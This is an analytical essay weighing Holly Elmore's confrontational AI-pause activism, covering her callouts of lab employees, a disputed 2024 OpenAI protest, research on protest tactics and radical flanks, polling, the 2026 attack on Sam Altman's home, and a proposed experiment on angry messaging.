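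Elmore replied that the benefit of the doubt is "what the AI industry depends on". People rarely admit to bad motives, so a rule against inferring them would protect anyone willing to lie. She calls such a rule "toxic charity". She is right that people sometimes have to judge motives, but calling someone out seldom requires it. Kokotajlo's warning about money and status, for example, didn't depend on knowing what any one employee was thinking.

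The votes on Carlsmith's essay give Shapira's objection a little support. One commenter accused Carlsmith of tying himself in knots to justify a job he knew deep down to be unconscionable. At one count, 16 people had voted to disagree with the comment and 3 to agree, compared with 6 and 3 for the essay itself. Another reader said the comment went beyond disagreement by implying that Carlsmith was rationalising an immoral decision. There are too few votes to prove much, but they suggest that some people who doubted his decision also disliked the accusation.

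According to Elmore, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to calling out AI company employees at all. She says he repeatedly compared it to executing prisoners of war and told her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. She replied that she was only using words, from a distance, to shame people for something they were actually doing. This is her side of a private conversation, and Yudkowsky might describe his objection differently.

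In a 2025 reply to Elmore, Chris Leong agreed that many people in AI governance lack courage. But Leong thought that shouting at people works better when someone has sketched "a clear and realistic path", and otherwise mostly causes strife. Elmore does tell people to quit, speak out and support outside regulation, though she admitted in *Selling out to AI companies* that this path is less clear than following a rich company's instructions. It leaves a lot for researchers with mostly technical skills to work out.

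### Holly's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who didn't help to build it. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore turns the threat on AI developers instead. She imagines a "warning shot", a disaster big enough to convince everyone of the danger but small enough to survive. Governments pause AI, and the public wants to know who was responsible. The developers may say they broke no law, but defendants at Nuremberg said that too. Elmore tells them they are "probably going to jail".

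Shapira wasn't persuaded. He thought campaigners should first get a law passed, then punish people who break it. Elmore replied that she wasn't proposing a particular policy. She rejected vigilante justice, wanted any trials to be international, and said prosecutors might offer leniency in exchange for help with safety. The essay was for people who could still leave AI companies. She thinks they see a pause only as missing out on wealth and glory, and forget that the world might blame them.

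The threat of a trial could backfire, because an executive who expects one after a pause has a reason to resist the pause and hide evidence of danger. A commenter on the essay had a better idea, which would reward company leaders for stopping early. If the companies pause soon, the commenter would accept their leaders being hailed as heroes and getting away with everything, and would demand a tribunal only if they carried on until a catastrophe.

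### The farewell to effective altruism

In a farewell post to the EA Forum, Elmore wrote that she had been hypocritical to tell people they couldn't change AI companies from within while she tried to change effective altruism from within. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving. She told the forum's members that they should all be ashamed of their complicity.

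Some readers who objected were already on Elmore's side. One had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts, and thought it was unwise to dismiss people like them. Another, who still identified as an effective altruist, told Elmore that much of what she said about people like them seemed "very off base". A third cited a survey in which only 5% of forum users wanted to accelerate AI.

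That survey, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, received 39 votes, so the 5% were two people. About 15 people either wanted an immediate pause or wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can. The organiser warned that the sample might be biased. In a comment on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the organiser added that typical forum users don't necessarily represent the movement's money, power or influence.

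Another forum member replied that the survey missed Elmore's point, because she was criticising people who think the companies may well kill everyone but stay friendly with them or take their salaries. A similar survey on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, suggests that such people exist and don't think they are doing anything wrong. Like Elmore, its roughly 30 voters generally preferred a global pause now or soon, but they agreed fairly strongly that safety jobs are acceptable, even at the less safe labs.

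In other forum comments, Elmore said she wanted people to join PauseAI because they believed in its approach, "not bc I was nice to them", and that the movement didn't need anyone who felt conflicted.

### Employees who spoke out or left in 2026

Elmore's claim that these jobs keep people quiet looked weaker after July 2026, when more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter supports the case for insider influence because it shows that employees can call for government action together and in public. But the signatories asked only for tools to control the pace, which is much less than the halt Elmore wants.

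In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to the danger in its newsletter *AISN #81*. This fits Elmore's view that people can do more good by leaving and speaking out. It also fits Cotton-Barratt's point about platforms, since a warning from a former Anthropic researcher is harder to dismiss. But Hubinger was still at Anthropic, and his job had not stopped him from talking about extinction. His personal estimate of the risk within a decade was more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

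In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, agreed with Elmore's advice to quit. Researchers who ignore an activist may listen to him, but his call to leave is not evidence of what people achieve after leaving. Elmore had been telling people to quit for eighteen months by then, though that doesn't show that she influenced Bengio or Coxon.

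A week after Bengio's post, Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the bank, which is Elmore's example of regulatory capture. In an earlier funding proposal, Elmore had asked how good evaluations could be if their designers were trying not to annoy the companies. The right to publish removes part of that worry, but it doesn't prevent the evaluators from becoming friends with Anthropic's staff.

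The arrangement is good evidence for working with the companies, since METR got a close look inside Anthropic without joining its payroll. Elmore could also cite it as evidence for outside pressure. METR grew out of ARC, which she said in 2023 companies might one day beg for evaluations, and Anthropic gave METR access after months of public alarm. The announcement doesn't establish whether Anthropic did so because of that pressure or because of its good relations with METR.

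## Whether anger costs credibility or wins public support

Critics worry that Elmore's approach will make campaigners lose credibility. Their best documented example is a protest that PauseAI US and a group called No AGI held outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 12 February 2024.

### The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

Elmore had planned a general protest against OpenAI. Then, on 10 January, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with its products. A week later TIME reported that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client, and Elmore made ending that relationship the protest's small ask. Her press release confused the usage policy with OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's mission. When Elmore noticed the mistake, she told the protesters, spent hours tracking down copies of it and added a correction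 to the announcement.

Mikhail Samin (2024), who had attended the protest, accepted in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* that this was an honest mistake. But he objected that the corrected announcement still left out what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon, which was open-source cybersecurity work with the research agency DARPA, along with talks about preventing suicide among veterans. It also omitted that the policy still banned customers from developing weapons. Samin added that the policy had never bound OpenAI itself, which could have signed a separate military contract at any time.

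The day after the protest, Samin spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn these details. He thought three or four pro-Palestinian activists might not have come if they had known. Some press coverage also left out the details. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quoted the announcement and mentioned the Pentagon without explaining what the work was, but The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* mentioned cybersecurity.

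Elmore replied that she hadn't expected readers to think of weapons, because she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to see it as a newcomer would. She regarded any military work as "a foot in the door" and would have kept the demand, but she agreed she should have removed the language implying that OpenAI was a hypocrite. Samin had warned her on 31 January that the wording might mislead people who didn't know the context. She said she had thought he was asking for more detail than she had room for. They disagree about whether she had already told him she didn't want more advice.

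Her fear about where the work would lead looks better founded now. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). But people deciding whether to protest in 2024 needed to know what OpenAI was doing then.

The announcement lost Elmore some credibility. One commenter on Samin's post, Jason, wrote that a newcomer who read it and later learned the details would be unlikely to listen to the organisation again. Another, who helps run LessWrong, had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but skipped this one because the messaging seemed deceptive. Anger had little to do with this, because a calm announcement that also failed to mention cybersecurity would have misled the same people. The LessWrong commenter thought there might be a connection, because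 the defiance needed to run a protest is hard to combine with rethinking its message. Elmore blamed logistics and panic. Either way, a campaigner can stay angry and have someone else check the facts, and Elmore decided that her first employee would check everything the group sent out.

### Anger and its audiences

Some forum users argue that rationalists tend to see outrage as a sign that the speaker has stopped thinking clearly, whereas most people expect someone who says a company might kill their children to be furious. Others reply that outrage attracts supporters who can't defend the case and may weaken it. At the OpenAI protest, for example, some participants did not know the facts behind the main demand.

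Transformer argued in 2026 that the AI safety movement needs ordinary people, regardless of what insiders think of their manners. It cited a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts on the community's mistakes, in which "being too insular" was one of the main complaints. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will inevitably deal with AI and that the voters who organise will shape the law. The commentator Anton Leicht disagreed. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects such a movement to drop extinction in favour of more popular issues, such as data centres.

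If outrage works better on the public than on rationalists, Elmore often directs it at the wrong audience. Few voters have heard of Carlsmith or Mowshowitz, and most readers of her attacks on them are probably rationalists, the group that likes outrage least. Her group is much more polite to Congress. She could answer that shaming insiders and winning over voters are separate aims, but then she could not use public support to justify the attacks.

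### Experiments on protest and public support

The best experiments on these questions come from other movements, mostly the climate and animal movements. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested whether scientists lose credibility by protesting. They had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and in others only ordinary citizens took part. Joining did not make the scientist less credible or lower readers' trust in environmental scientists generally. But it also didn't win more support for the activists or turn readers against oil and gas drilling. An AI researcher could probably attend one of Elmore's protests without losing the public's trust, though colleagues might be less forgiving. The experiment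 did not test how people react when a researcher calls a colleague a sellout.

More extreme protest seems to put people off. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property than to movements that behaved more moderately. Feinberg and colleagues concluded that people saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the movement and therefore supported it less.

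*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a similar result from a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Those who read about activists occupying an office building, blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure were less supportive of the activists and of climate policies than a control group, and the more extreme the action, the larger the effect. In two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, Nylund and colleagues also found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying they saw no loss of support for the wider cause.

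PauseAI US gets permits, checks its signs for anything that might suggest violence and, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, assigns a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. Its protests are much closer to the moderate marches in these experiments than to the road blockades, so the results give little reason to expect a backlash.

These studies are harder to apply to callouts. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's earlier working paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (2017), counted "inflammatory rhetoric" as an extreme tactic. Onlookers who think it cruel to call a philosopher a sellout may well react as people did to the vandalism. But a harsh post about one person doesn't inconvenience thousands of strangers the way a blocked highway does, so these studies can't show how large the effect would be.

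### The radical flank effect

Even an unpopular group might help its allies. A movement's more confrontational wing can increase public support for its moderate wing by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison, or reduce it if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. This influence on support for the moderates is called the radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 participants, on whether one activist group's radicalism affects support for a moderate group. People first read about a group with moderate or radical aims and moderate or radical tactics, then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the second group was 5.01 when the first group held peaceful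 demonstrations and 5.25 when it blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks in blood. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, average support was 69.3 when the first group used moderate tactics and 73.2 when it used radical ones. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Whether the first group's aims were moderate or radical made no reliable difference to support for the second group.

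These findings weaken the case for PauseAI US as a useful radical flank. Its aim is radical but its tactics are lawful, and in these experiments only radical tactics helped the moderates. Its aim could even reduce support for the group itself. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics, but from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animal products. A pause in AI development is much more popular than ending all use of animal products, so the drop in support should be smaller.

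Evidence from real protests is mixed. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in the result. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* links the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil (p=0.004). The researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so something else may have influenced those who did. The much larger French experiment found no radical flank effect.

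In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. When coverage of the disruptive group Last Generation increased, articles and left-leaning readers' comments became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, while right-leaning readers' comments became less favourable. These patterns did not hold over longer periods.

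Mayrhofer and colleagues also found that after angrier coverage of climate protests, articles were less favourable to Fridays for Future but readers' comments were more favourable. Much of that anger may have been aimed at the protesters, so the result doesn't show what happens when protesters sound angry.

Their review of earlier research is more helpful to Elmore. Psychologists have linked anger to collective action, and often linked sadness and anxiety to withdrawal. Anger may therefore be better at getting supporters of a cause to act than at persuading people who don't already agree. Elmore thinks most Americans already agree with her and need a push to contact Congress, and anger is a sensible choice for that purpose.

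### What the polls say about a pause

Elmore's claim that 60 to 80% of Americans support her group's platform depends heavily on what people are asked. In the 2023 surveys, 82% agreed that AI development should go slowly and deliberately, but only 51 to 61% favoured a pause, and the open letter that prompted the question called for a pause of just six months. Her range therefore fits support for caution better than support for an indefinite halt.

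More recent polling shows that many people are uneasy about AI. In an NBC News poll reported by Transformer, voters' net opinion of AI was even lower than their net opinion of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. But people can dislike AI without wanting a treaty to stop it, and extinction may not be their main worry. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

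Angry advocacy can't have created this unease on its own. The YouGov poll found a majority for a pause before Meindertsma founded PauseAI and before Elmore held any protests, and her callouts began two and a half years later. People have had plenty of other reasons to worry, including their jobs and AI executives' own warnings. Protest can raise concern. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that it did in Germany, where neither legal nor confrontational protests backfired. But the climate strikes were a mass movement, while PauseAI US protests have mostly drawn dozens of people. High public concern also doesn't prove that Elmore's anger has been harmless, because her group may be too small for its effect, good or bad, to show up in national polls.

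### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Authorities say he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman and was carrying a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, among other crimes. His lawyer called it a "property crime, at best", as Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

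Within days, people were blaming those who warn about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, blamed Elmore in particular. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence "but is raising the stakes about doom", and that such talk can radicalise young, anxious followers.

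PauseAI condemned the attack. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that the suspect had attended none of its events and that moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. It argued that frightened people need a peaceful way to act, and that without one they may act alone. Elmore told Goldman that critics had "really smeared" her group by linking it to the attack.

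If the authorities are right about the document, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive. But that fear can't be traced to Elmore in particular. The suspect posted on the global organisation's server, and AI executives, including Altman, have also warned that AI could be catastrophic. Transformer adds that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is rough, but it makes Weiss-Blatt's account less likely.

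Her charge is also about predicting doom, which a calm researcher can do just as well as an angry one. Anger at named people is a separate risk, because it gives a frightened person someone to blame. Prosecutors say the suspect's document listed AI executives by name. PauseAI US tries to limit this risk at its protests by banning language that anyone could take as a threat. Elmore's callouts don't threaten violence, but they single people out, and she has less control over what a stranger does with a post than over a sign at a rally.

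The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. The center objected to what they implied about violence, so the case shows the risk of making threats more than the risk of moral criticism.

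The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. Simpson and colleagues expected that benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convince the public that the radicals and moderates are the same people. Krishnan's remark about "doomers" encourages that confusion. Elmore expects the public to learn the difference as it becomes more familiar with AI.

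### A test of angry messages

A randomised experiment could show how anger affects each of the audiences Elmore cares about. Researchers would write calm and angry versions of a short message asking readers to press Congress for a treaty to pause AI, with each version aimed at either an AI company or an invented employee. All versions would state the same facts, so that the effect of a mistake like the one in the 2024 announcement would not be attributed to anger. Using an invented employee would avoid harming a real one.

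To test the public's response, the researchers could add a control group that reads something unrelated. If the effect of anger is as small as the radical flank effect in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, they would need about 800 people in each of the five groups, or 4,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. They should measure trust in the speaker, support for a pause and support for more moderate AI safety groups, and count how many people write to Congress. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

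Legislators are harder to study because Congress has only 535 voting members. PauseAI US volunteers already write to them, though, and could randomly make each letter calm or angry, then compare how many offices reply or agree to a meeting. This test would detect only a fairly large difference, but one on state legislators, who number more than 7,000, could detect a smaller one.

Company staff would be the hardest to recruit, and those who took part might be unusually open to criticism. An anonymous survey could still ask whether they would raise a safety concern, sign a public letter or consider leaving after reading each version. Elmore expects an insult to reach their conscience, while Mowshowitz told her that her attacks made him less likely to do what she wanted. If anger got the public to write to Congress but made staff less willing to speak up, she could express it at rallies and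 leave it out of her posts about employees.
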